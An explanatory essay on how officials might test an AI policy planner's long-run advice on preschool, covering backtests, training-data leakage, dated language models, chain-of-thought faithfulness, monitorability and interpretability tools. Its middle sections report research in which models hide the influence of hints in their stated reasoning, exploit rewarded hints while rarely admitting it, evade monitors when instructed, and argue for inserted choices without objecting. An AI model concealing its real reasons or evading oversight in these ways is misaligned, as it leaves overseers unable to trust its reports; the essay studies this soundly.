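Boston's preschool programme had no apparent effect on school test scores, but it raised high school graduation by 6 percentage points, the share of students taking the SAT college admission test by 9, and college enrolment by 8. A government that judged the programme by test scores alone would have missed these gains. The effects on disciplinary outcomes and graduation were larger for boys. Gray-Lobe and colleagues did not have test scores from school entry for these children, but later groups in the same programme scored higher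 at first and then lost their lead in primary school.

An index based on scores at the end of preschool would probably have predicted benefits in both places. One based on third-grade scores would have predicted harm in Tennessee and no effect in Boston. Behaviour fits the known results better. It improved in Boston, where more students went to college, and worsened in Tennessee, where scores fell. Pathak, one of the Boston researchers, told MIT News that behaviour is relevant to whether people go to college. But an analyst who therefore gives behaviour a large weight has chosen it after seeing the results of two programmes.

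Sixth-grade results are only surrogates for adult outcomes. Durkin and colleagues cite a sibling study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, in which children who attended did better as adults even though their test gains had faded. A later analysis followed the same sample for longer and found smaller adult benefits. Among children who attended Head Start more recently, the effects were mostly negative. Tennessee's children could therefore do better as adults than their scores suggest. Boston's results from around 2000 may not apply to a preschool that opens now.

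A government that runs its own lottery can test an index before the 2050s by using it to predict intermediate results. It could use results at age five to predict scores and behaviour at seven, publish the prediction, and check it two years later. In Tennessee, a prediction of a lasting early lead would have failed within a year. In Boston, though, the same check on test scores would have counted against a programme that later sent more children to college. The government should therefore decide in advance which intermediate results would make it stop, and include behaviour and attendance as well as scores.

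## Testing the planner on the past

A *backtest* uses past cases, such as the millions of people who started school decades ago and have already turned 30. The planner receives only what people knew at some past date, and officials compare its answer with what happened afterward. If the planner would have given good advice in 1975, the cabinet may have some reason to trust it now.

Suppose officials want to know how the planner would have judged a national expansion of preschool in 1975. They would take four steps:

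1. Fix the date and the decision. Officials choose the country, the year and the options before looking up the results, because otherwise they may pick famous successes and failures.
2. Restrict the information. The planner receives the research, news and statistics available at the end of 1974. The statistics should be the figures as first published, since agencies often revise them later.
3. Obtain the recommendation and its predicted effects. The planner gives a range for each effect, such as the share of pupils finishing school in 1989 or average earnings at age 30 in 2001.
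4. Compare the predictions with what followed, and with a simple rule such as "no change".

Officials should score the predicted effects as well as the recommendation, because with only two options, someone choosing at random would pick the better one half the time.

### Four windows and one branch

The years from 1901 to 2025 contain only four separate 30-year windows per country. Starting a new window every year gives 96, but neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 years. If events in different years are unrelated, windows that start *k* years apart have a correlation of 1 − *k*/30. An average over all 96 is then about as precise as an average over 3.6 independent windows, slightly worse than using the four separate ones, because overlapping windows give years in the middle of the period much more weight than years near its ends.

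Adding countries helps more, but countries go through the same wars and oil shocks. Twenty countries with four windows each make 80 cases. If countries in the same window have a correlation of 0.2, the 80 cases carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Even if the planner got all 17 right, its failure rate could still be as high as 16%. Trying many versions of the planner on so few cases would also favour whichever version got lucky.

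History also records only the results of the policies a country chose, so officials can't see what other policies would have done. To score a causal prediction, they need a *natural experiment*, an event that treats similar people differently for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Boston's preschool lotteries are one example. Officials could give the planner the research available in 1996, ask how much a preschool place would raise on-time college enrolment, and compare its answer with the 8-percentage-point increase that researchers later found.

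Natural experiments can't supply an answer for every link. A lottery, like a small trial, misses systemic effects. Comparing regions that opened preschools at different times would capture more of them, if few people or employers moved between the regions.

### What climate models got right

Climate science is a favourable case. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. This is a stricter test than a backtest because the modellers published before the warming happened. In a backtest, modellers may have adjusted their models to fit the temperatures they reproduce.

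A projection can go wrong in its physics or in its assumptions about emissions. Emissions and other influences change the climate through *forcing*, a change in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. To judge the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

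Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The researchers calculated the same ratio from observations and compared the two.

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming over time. Four showed too much warming and three too little. Once the researchers allowed for errors in the assumed forcing, 14 matched. A projection counted as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero, which is more likely when the uncertainty is large.

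The best-known climate projection shows why errors in a model's inputs should be separated from errors in the model itself. James Hansen presented it to the US Congress in 1988, and the scenario his group called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming that methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, would increase faster than they did. The model's relation between forcing and temperature was consistent with observations.

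The correction can also show that a projection was accurate partly by luck. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had a skill of 0.91 on temperature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Its skill on the relation between forcing and temperature was only 0.41. Like several other early models, Mitchell's ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made it warm too quickly. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so a test of temperature alone would have made the model's physics look more accurate than it was.

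In a summary on RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, one of the researchers concludes that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The conclusion is reasonable, but the 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because they all concern one planet and cover overlapping decades, and five come from two papers by Hansen's group.

A similar correction is fair for a preschool planner that estimated the value of schooling well but failed to predict a recession. However, such corrections could excuse almost any failure, so officials should decide before the test which inputs to correct, and include only those they can measure independently. Even with the correction, a treasury that needed the predicted tax revenue would still be short of money, whichever part of the forecast was wrong.

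The planner's subject is also harder to predict than the climate, because employers, parents and teachers may all behave differently from one generation to the next, whereas carbon dioxide trapped heat in 2000 just as it had in 1970.

### The disputed record of *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, tried to model society. Its computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, resources and pollution, and produced several scenarios through 2100. In most of them, continued growth ended in decline.

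Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, points out that *The Limits to Growth* never predicted that resources would run out by 1990, though people have dismissed the book for doing so. The downturns in the book's graphs all come after 2000. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner found that the world was following the "business as usual" scenario, which ends in collapse. Herrington compared newer data on ten variables, including population and food per person, with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. The table shows how often each scenario was closest to the data, counting ties for every scenario involved.

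| Scenario | What it assumes | How it ends | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual, more resources | Twice the natural resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Also a change in social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

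Herrington concludes that growth could halt within about a decade, since both of the closest scenarios show this, but only one of them ends in collapse. The four scenarios barely diverge before 2020, so the data could hardly distinguish between them. For human welfare, the technology scenario was judged the best fit only because its error in the rate of change was 40%, below the 50% cut-off, while the others' errors were above it. Herrington warns that a few more years of data could alter such results.

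The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices, which would lead people to use substitutes. Data from before any severe shortage can't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what happens during one.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted World3 to later data and still found overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. The update mainly raised the peaks of most variables and delayed them by a few years. If every refit can postpone the downturn, growth that continues past the predicted date won't refute the model.

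For the preschool backtest, officials should therefore look for a period when rival theories predict different results. To test link 6 (whether wages hold when whole cohorts gain), they would need a country where the share of pupils finishing school rose quickly.

### When the planner has read the ending

The climate modellers of 1970 could not know the temperatures of 2000, but a language model tested on advising the government of 1975 was probably trained on text about the next fifty years. *Leakage* occurs when a model has information about later events that it is supposed to lack for the test. Withholding later documents from the planner during the test doesn't prevent leakage, because it may have been trained on them.

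Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for it. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose training data end in December 2023, only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date. The model had to answer whether the share price went up or down that day, or reply "unknown". The researchers read off the probability it gave each answer and added the first two:

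lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020. The company had just announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares roughly quadrupled at their peak that day. The prompt did not mention the loan, so the model must have drawn on its training. Across companies, the average propensity was well above zero for years before the cutoff and fell almost to zero right after it.

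High recall doesn't prove that a model uses what it recalls when it forecasts. Gao and colleagues therefore had the model predict share prices from news headlines, and found that it did better where its recall was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in measured recall strengthened the link between the model's forecasts and the next day's returns by about a third. The pattern disappeared for 2024, after the training data ended.

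Officials could give the planner a similar test by naming only a country and a year and asking whether graduation rates rose. They would need access to the model's answer probabilities, which some developers don't provide. The test would also miss more general hindsight. A planner that couldn't reproduce any statistic from 1990 could still base its advice on the fact that computers raised the pay of educated workers, which nobody advising a government in 1975 could have been sure of.

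Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which neither hiding names nor telling a model to ignore later events prevented recall. Natural experiments make leakage more likely, because the planner's training data probably includes the published studies that provide the answers. Officials could instead commission a new analysis of old school and tax records and, as with unpublished trials, keep the result private until the planner has answered.

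### Models that stop at a date

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before the test date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) produced the ChronoGPT-Instruct models, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, has the earliest cutoff of the three and was trained mostly on digitised books.

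The table also includes two historical models that Luo and colleagues describe but did not build: Ranke-4B, by economic historians, and Talkie-1930, by another group. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and tokens are the words or parts of words it reads.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Result of leakage tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | Text becomes harder to predict after each cutoff |
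| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Similar to a 1.8-billion model | 70 billion tokens | 1999 to 2024 | Named no later US president correctly |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Showed knowledge of up to 0.6% of later events |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913 to 1946 | Not among the models that Luo and colleagues tested |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | Showed knowledge of up to 0.9% of later events |

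Modern information is hard to keep out of collections of old text. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from scanned books, but TypewriterLM still showed knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a journal series that had begun before 1913. The library catalogue gave every volume the first one's date, so later volumes had passed the date filter.

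Teaching a dated model to follow instructions can also cause leakage, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an example answer only if nearly all its words came from a pre-1913 source passage. Yan and colleagues used a similar rule. A third team, He and colleagues, had a modern model reject examples that mentioned anything later than 1999. They admit this check could miss some.

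One way to check a finished model is to measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. The historical models that Luo and colleagues tested assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model showed no such drop. Another check uses words that have changed meaning. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained a small model of 109 million parameters on text from 1976 to 1995. They hid words such as "token" in pairs of sentences, one using the older sense (a token of gratitude) and the other the newer sense (a cryptocurrency token). On average, the model gave the hidden word about 16 times as much probability in the older sense as in the newer one.

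A weak model can pass some of these checks because it knows little. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on nineteenth-century London texts, showed no knowledge of events after its cutoff, but under the strict marking scheme it also failed every question about events before the cutoff. TypewriterLM answered only 6.2% of the questions about events before its cutoff correctly, so its low leakage rate is weaker evidence than it would be for a model that knew more about that period.

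### Which way leakage pushes the score

Dated models let researchers measure how much hindsight changes a result. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. For each headline, they compared a model whose training ended before that year with the 2024 model. When the earlier models' ratings were one standard deviation higher, the next day's returns were 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher, compared with 33.0 for the 2024 model. The part of the later model's rating that differed from the earlier one's also predicted returns on its own, at 26.4 basis points per standard deviation, which they attribute to hindsight.

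He and his colleagues made a cruder comparison. A trading strategy based on ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 0.95, while the same strategy with a larger modern model reached 1.76. At least 54% of the larger model's performance therefore did not depend on leakage. The rest may reflect leakage, the larger model's greater ability, or both.

A leaky backtest may not show the best a planner could have done. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues used models that forecast stock market returns from past returns alone, with a separate version trained up to the end of each year. For each forecast, they compared a version trained only on earlier data with versions also trained on later data. In the main US tests, the later versions were less accurate in 18 of 20 comparisons.

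Adding a year of data from before the forecast date slightly improved accuracy, while adding the first year from after it made accuracy clearly worse, so normal updating doesn't explain the loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later markets may not hold in earlier ones. But when the models were trained on companies worldwide, the typical effect of later data on US forecasts became slightly positive.

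These models handled numbers rather than text, which may be why the result differs from DatedGPT's. Remembering that Kodak's shares soared helps a model with a headline about Kodak, but a general pattern from the 2010s may mislead it about the 1990s. A preschool planner might get the right answer only because it remembers a famous study, or the wrong one because it assumes that employers in 1975 valued computer skills. Its score could therefore be too high or too low, so officials couldn't correct for leakage by subtracting a fixed amount.

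### A different adviser

Tests of a small dated model provide limited evidence about the planner whose advice the cabinet is considering. The 2024 DatedGPT model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, which is about what guessing would achieve. It could fail to predict the effects of preschool even if a much more capable planner would succeed, and if it did succeed, it might be relying on a simple pattern that the planner doesn't use.

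A long horizon widens the gap. Checking a 26-year prediction by 2026 requires a model with a cutoff no later than 2000. DatedGPT's earliest cutoff is 2013, so it can't be used. The earliest ChronoGPT model just qualifies, but He and colleagues note that a modern model of similar size was trained on 31 times as much text. Developers could spend more on training, but they can't obtain more text from before 1913 than has survived. A model with a 1913 cutoff would also lack methods that the planner relies on, including modern randomised trials.

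To apply a dated model's score to the planner, the cabinet would have to assume that the two reason in much the same way and make similar mistakes. Nobody has shown this, and their difference in ability makes it unlikely.

Dated models are more useful for testing a method. Officials could have one forecast old cases twice, first directly and then after listing causal links, to see whether the list helps. Kakhbod and Li suggest dividing the work by task. They think a large modern model is fairly safe for tasks such as summarising or classifying a document, because the answer is in the text, but that hindsight does most harm in forecasting. A modern planner could therefore extract figures from reports written before 1975, and a simple published formula could turn them into a forecast. This would test the formula and the extraction, but not the planner's own judgement.

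### When a policy relies on an old pattern

A perfectly clean backtest can still mislead, because people may change their behaviour once a government relies on a pattern in the old data. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

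For decades, people expect inflation of 2%. When inflation is higher than that, firms hire more workers, and unemployment falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A planner that learns this pattern passes every backtest on those decades. It then advises the government to hold inflation at 6%, predicting that unemployment will fall from 6% to 4%. But workers and firms soon come to expect 6% inflation, so inflation no longer exceeds expectations, and unemployment returns to 6%.

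Parents could undermine the preschool forecast in a similar way. In the old data, children who attended preschool may also have had parents who read to them in the evenings. If the state promises every child a place, some parents may leave reading to the school. The measured benefit of preschool would then shrink, even though the planner had estimated it correctly for past families.

Lucas's remedy was to model the aims and constraints behind people's choices, because a new policy is less likely to change those. The planner would have to estimate why parents read to their children, instead of how much they read in 1975. That is difficult, and the estimate needs its own test. The best backtests for testing it cover a large policy change, which leaves even fewer cases than the four windows per country.

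Under the critique, the old patterns most at risk of breaking are those in links that depend on what parents, teachers or employers expect, including link 6. Other patterns can still hold. For example, four-year-olds will probably learn letters in much the same way whoever pays for the classroom.

### When people believe the forecast

A forecast can also change behaviour by itself, before any policy takes effect. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to cases in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Suppose employers would pay former preschoolers 4% more if nobody had made a forecast. Each percentage point that the planner forecasts adds half a point, because employers take the forecast as a sign that these applicants are better:

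actual pay advantage = 4% + 0.5 × forecast advantage

If the planner forecasts 4%, the advantage turns out to be 6%. If it is then retrained on that result and forecasts 6% for the next generation, the advantage becomes 7%. Only a forecast of 8% comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining can reach a stable model if people react weakly enough to the forecasts, but with preschool each round would take 26 years.

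A backtest would score the planner differently because nobody in 1975 heard its forecast. The correct answer for that year is 4%, so a forecast of 8% would fail. In use, the same forecast would match the former preschoolers' pay advantage exactly. But half of that advantage would come from employers' belief in the forecast, and employers might fund that half by offering other applicants less, in which case the country would collect little extra tax from it.

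A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If the planner warns that preschools will run short of teachers, more students may train as teachers, and the shortage may never appear. The warning would then look like an error in the record, even though it was useful. Officials would have to examine how the planner arrived at its forecast to learn whether it had allowed for such reactions.

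## Inspecting the planner's model and its stated reasoning

Officials who ask how the planner reached its preschool forecast could receive a simulation, a written argument or a readout of the activity inside its neural network. People call all three transparency, but each exposes different mistakes.

| What officials receive | What they can find wrong | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit simulation, with its equations and numbers | Bad arithmetic, implausible numbers, a single assumption that decides the result | Why the planner chose those equations, and whether they will fit the 2050s |
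| A written justification from a language model | False facts, misread studies, steps that don't follow | Anything that influenced the answer but isn't in the text |
| A view of the computation inside the network | Concepts that affect the answer but are missing from the text | How those concepts fit together, and any computation the tools can't read |

### Equations that anyone can read

Suppose the planner's simulation contains the following calculation, with numbers invented for illustration. A preschool place costs $10,000 when the child is four. From age 22, in year 18, the treasury gains $1,000 a year in extra tax and lower spending, and the count stops in year 35:

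net benefit = −10,000 + Σ 1,000/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, for *t* from 18 to 35

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the calculation marks down later money. $1,000 received in year 26 counts as $598 today at a 2% rate and $361 at 4%.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing an assumption and recording how the result changes. The table does this for the discount rate and for how long the gain lasts.

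| Discount rate | Net benefit if the gain lasts 18 years | Net benefit if it lasts 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$8,000 | +$4,000 |
| 1% | +$3,800 | +$1,000 |
| 2% | +$700 | −$1,400 |
| 3% | −$1,700 | −$3,200 |
| 4% | −$3,500 | −$4,600 |

If the gain lasts 18 years, preschool repays its cost at a discount rate of 2% but not at 3%, and it breaks even at about 2.3%. Anyone with the equation can find this in minutes without knowing anything about child development. The 35-year limit also matters, because if the gain continued to age 65 and the calculation counted all of it, the net benefit at 3% would be about $4,700.

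Officials can miss a problem if they change only one assumption at a time. Suppose the rate starts at 2% and the gain lasts 18 years. Raising only the rate, to 2.2%, still leaves a net benefit of about $180, and shortening only the gain, to 17 years, leaves about $210. Making both changes produces a loss of about $290, so officials should also vary the assumptions together.

This kind of analysis finds the assumptions that matter most, but it can't supply the right values for them. It also can't vary something the equation leaves out. The $1,000 stays the same however many children attend, so changing the discount rate won't show what happens if link 6 fails and employers stop paying extra for schooling. A readable equation can lack support, like the damage curves in climate-economy models. Ptolemy's model of the planets was readable and predicted their positions well, but it was wrong about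 how they move.

The simulation also doesn't show why the planner used 2%. If the planner had tried several rates and kept one that favoured preschool, the equation would be the same. Officials might look for the explanation in the planner's written reasoning.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Officials can check its facts and logic, but it is *faithful* only if its steps match the process that produced the answer.

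Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks it is correct. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched answers

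In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints that influence their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

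Those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A cabinet that receives only the planner's final report could therefore miss most of the influences that the chain of thought would reveal.

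The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as crediting a hint. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time.

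Officials could run a similar test on the preschool advice. They would ask for the recommendation many times and add a sentence to half the requests saying that the finance minister supports preschool. If the planner recommends preschool in 50% of runs without the sentence and 80% of runs with it, but hardly any justification mentions the minister, the justifications are incomplete. This test works only for influences that officials can add or remove. If the planner favours education because of a slant in its training text, that influence is present in every run, so officials have no runs without it for comparison.

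An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader, usually another AI model, can work out specific facts about a model's behaviour from that model's output. In its *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests run under ordinary conditions, in which nobody gave Astra a reason to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol read the chains of thought and judged, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether a coding agent had cheated. It did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with the older model's, mainly because Astra's were shorter and sometimes almost empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

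In two of the tests the gap remained. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra acknowledged the opinion's influence in its final answers more often than its predecessor had, so officials should read the chain of thought and the final report together. In separate tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests like these and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

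For a planner, the most important finding may be how much Astra can do without writing anything down. OpenAI found that the range of such tasks had greatly expanded, but saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. A long calculation of preschool's costs would therefore probably still appear in its written reasoning, but a quick judgement that wages will hold in the 2050s might not, even though it could decide the result.

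Models' reasoning could become harder to inspect. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is confident that the design isn't why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, but the experts' concern is about later models.

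The chain of thought may also contain information that people can't get by reading it as English. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained small models to read another model's chain of thought and predict how often that model would repeat its answer and how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer. The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. The models they made predictions about were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

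Levy and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation needed to rerun a model for every question, but a cabinet considering one large programme can rerun the planner many times. Although nobody can read the model's equations, officials can still do a sensitivity analysis by removing evidence and seeing how often the recommendation changes. Suppose the planner recommends preschool in nine runs out of ten, and in only three out of ten when officials remove the Boston lottery study from its evidence. If the written case barely mentions that study, it understates an important premise.

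### Looking inside the network

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to choose the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between represent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), they introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it measures how small changes in the list *h*_ℓ affect the final list at the same word and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

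*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ]

Applying *J*_ℓ to one of the model's internal states, which is a list of numbers, ranks the words that the state tends to lead the model to produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the ranking included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

In one experiment directly relevant to written policy advice, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then inserted the start of a reply that picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" rose sharply in the internal ranking, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the inserted option without stating any objection. When the inserted choice was plainly incorrect, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. A persuasive case for preschool may therefore not show what the planner would have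 recommended in response to a neutrally worded request, especially when the choice depends on values rather than facts.

The lens also provides some evidence about what causes a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect on ethical principles, which lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test about fabricated software bugs. Removing the internal directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so those concepts must have been affecting the model's behaviour.

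Following a long argument is much harder. The lens produces single words and doesn't show how they relate. If "wages", "graduates" and "fall" rank highly, the planner may have concluded that wages will fall as the number of graduates grows, or that they won't. Some rankings make no sense to the researchers, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Computation that has become automatic can also bypass the part of the network that the lens reads. The idea that education raises earnings is so common that a planner might apply it automatically, and the lens would then show little trace of it even though the whole recommendation depends on it.

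Other tools have different limitations. Some diagram the computation behind one output, but Levy and colleagues point out that methods built to explain a single word don't extend naturally to reasoning thousands of words long. Others describe an internal state in full sentences, which can express relations between concepts but are more likely to describe things that aren't there. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging suspicious behaviour but do not call it sufficient for monitoring.

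Inspection could still help the cabinet. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". If similar words appeared in the planner while it wrote about preschool, the cabinet would have a reason to distrust the advice. But an honest planner can still be wrong about the labour market of the 2050s, and even a complete account of its computation would show only how it reached its estimate.

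### Trusting a process that nobody understands

Some philosophers think that people can trust a process's results without understanding the process. A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know everything relevant to judging its results. Schmidt and Blatt, who take this definition from Paul Humphreys, observe that most advanced computer systems are opaque because no human could check every step.

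Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that scientists can't have rationally grounded trust in one another when their work relies on opaque AI, partly because an AI application isn't a suitable object of trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that trust in such science doesn't require full transparency.

Juan Durán's *computational reliabilism* is a detailed defence of opaque systems. In reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Durán builds on a version by Alvin Goldman, whose advice on choosing between experts relies heavily on track records. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't have to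 know how it works, just as people trust their eyesight without understanding the retina.

Durán doesn't think a high accuracy score is enough to justify believing a system's output. He discusses a 2016 system that sorted about 1,850 photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. He argues that nobody should believe its verdicts, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the system did not account for. Knowing exactly which facial features it used would not have justified its verdicts either.

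Instead, he looks for *reliability indicators*, which include a system's technical performance, its fit with established science, and whether its results survive testing and debate among experts. An earlier version of the theory, in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), listed a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations among the sources of reliability.

This defence is hard to apply to preschool because nobody can measure how often the planner's thirty-year recommendations succeed. A cabinet that accepts reliabilism therefore still can't tell whether the planner meets its condition. The planner's overall accuracy could hide failures on long-run questions. If it answers 95% of 990 short-run questions correctly and gets all ten long-run ones wrong, its overall accuracy is still 94%. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only in some settings, and mentions IBM's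 Watson for Oncology, which succeeded in the United States but whose recommendations often differed from the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

The best reply is that reliability is a propensity, meaning how often a process would produce true results if the relevant cases arose. A process can have one before it has any track record. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, which people trust partly because their makers used the laws of optics, so a new microscope deserves some trust before anyone has looked through it. Similarly, the planner might deserve trust if it used tested methods and sound economics, and if independent experts had examined its work.

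The reply shows that the planner could be reliable without a record, and that the cabinet could have some evidence of this. The strength of that evidence depends on the reasons for trusting the indicators. Microscope makers rely on the laws of optics because people have tested those laws many times, including with lenses much like the new one. Durán himself observes that good practices tend to last when their success is visible. No comparable experience shows which features of a planner go with success over thirty years. To treat the indicators as strong evidence about link 6, the cabinet would need the same kind of extrapolation assumption as for short-run forecasting scores.

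Computational reliabilism therefore works best on links that a survey or a trial can soon check, which are the links where the cabinet needs it least. For link 6, a published wage curve would help more, because economists could calculate how wrong the curve would have to be before preschool stopped paying for itself.

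## Testing the argument for contradictions and against opponents

Officials can test the planner's argument even if nobody understands how the planner works. They can ask it many related questions and look for answers that can't all be true, or have a rival argue against its recommendation in front of a judge. They can run both tests without waiting until the 2050s to learn how preschool turned out.

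### Answers that can't all be true

The rules of probability connect the answers to related questions:

- A claim and its negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- Two claims together: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- A claim that implies another: if A can't happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

Suppose officials ask the planner three questions in separate sessions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. It gives a 60% chance that wages hold when whole cohorts gain (link 6), a 50% chance that preschool repays its cost if wages hold, and a 45% chance that both happen. But multiplying the first two answers gives a 30% chance of both. At least one of the three numbers is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

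One way to measure a contradiction is to work out how much money someone could make from it. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays $1, a trader could make three bets with the planner. The trader sells the planner a bet that preschool repays its cost and wages hold for 45 cents. The trader then buys a bet that preschool repays its cost for 50 cents, refunded if wages don't hold. The trader also buys half a bet on wages holding for 30 cents, which pays 50 cents if they do. The table shows the trader's gains and losses in cents.

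| What happens | Bet sold on both events | Refundable bet | Half-bet on wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages don't hold | +45 | 0 | −30 | +15 |
| Wages hold and preschool repays its cost | −55 | +50 | +20 | +15 |
| Wages hold and preschool doesn't repay its cost | +45 | −50 | +20 | +15 |

The trader gains 15 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning they could all be correct together, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

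Larger bets would bring larger profits, so a fair measure has to limit them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a market in which prices move against the trader as the bets grow. Their *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee there. For the multiplication rule it is

V = −2 ln(√(*abc*) + √((1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*)))

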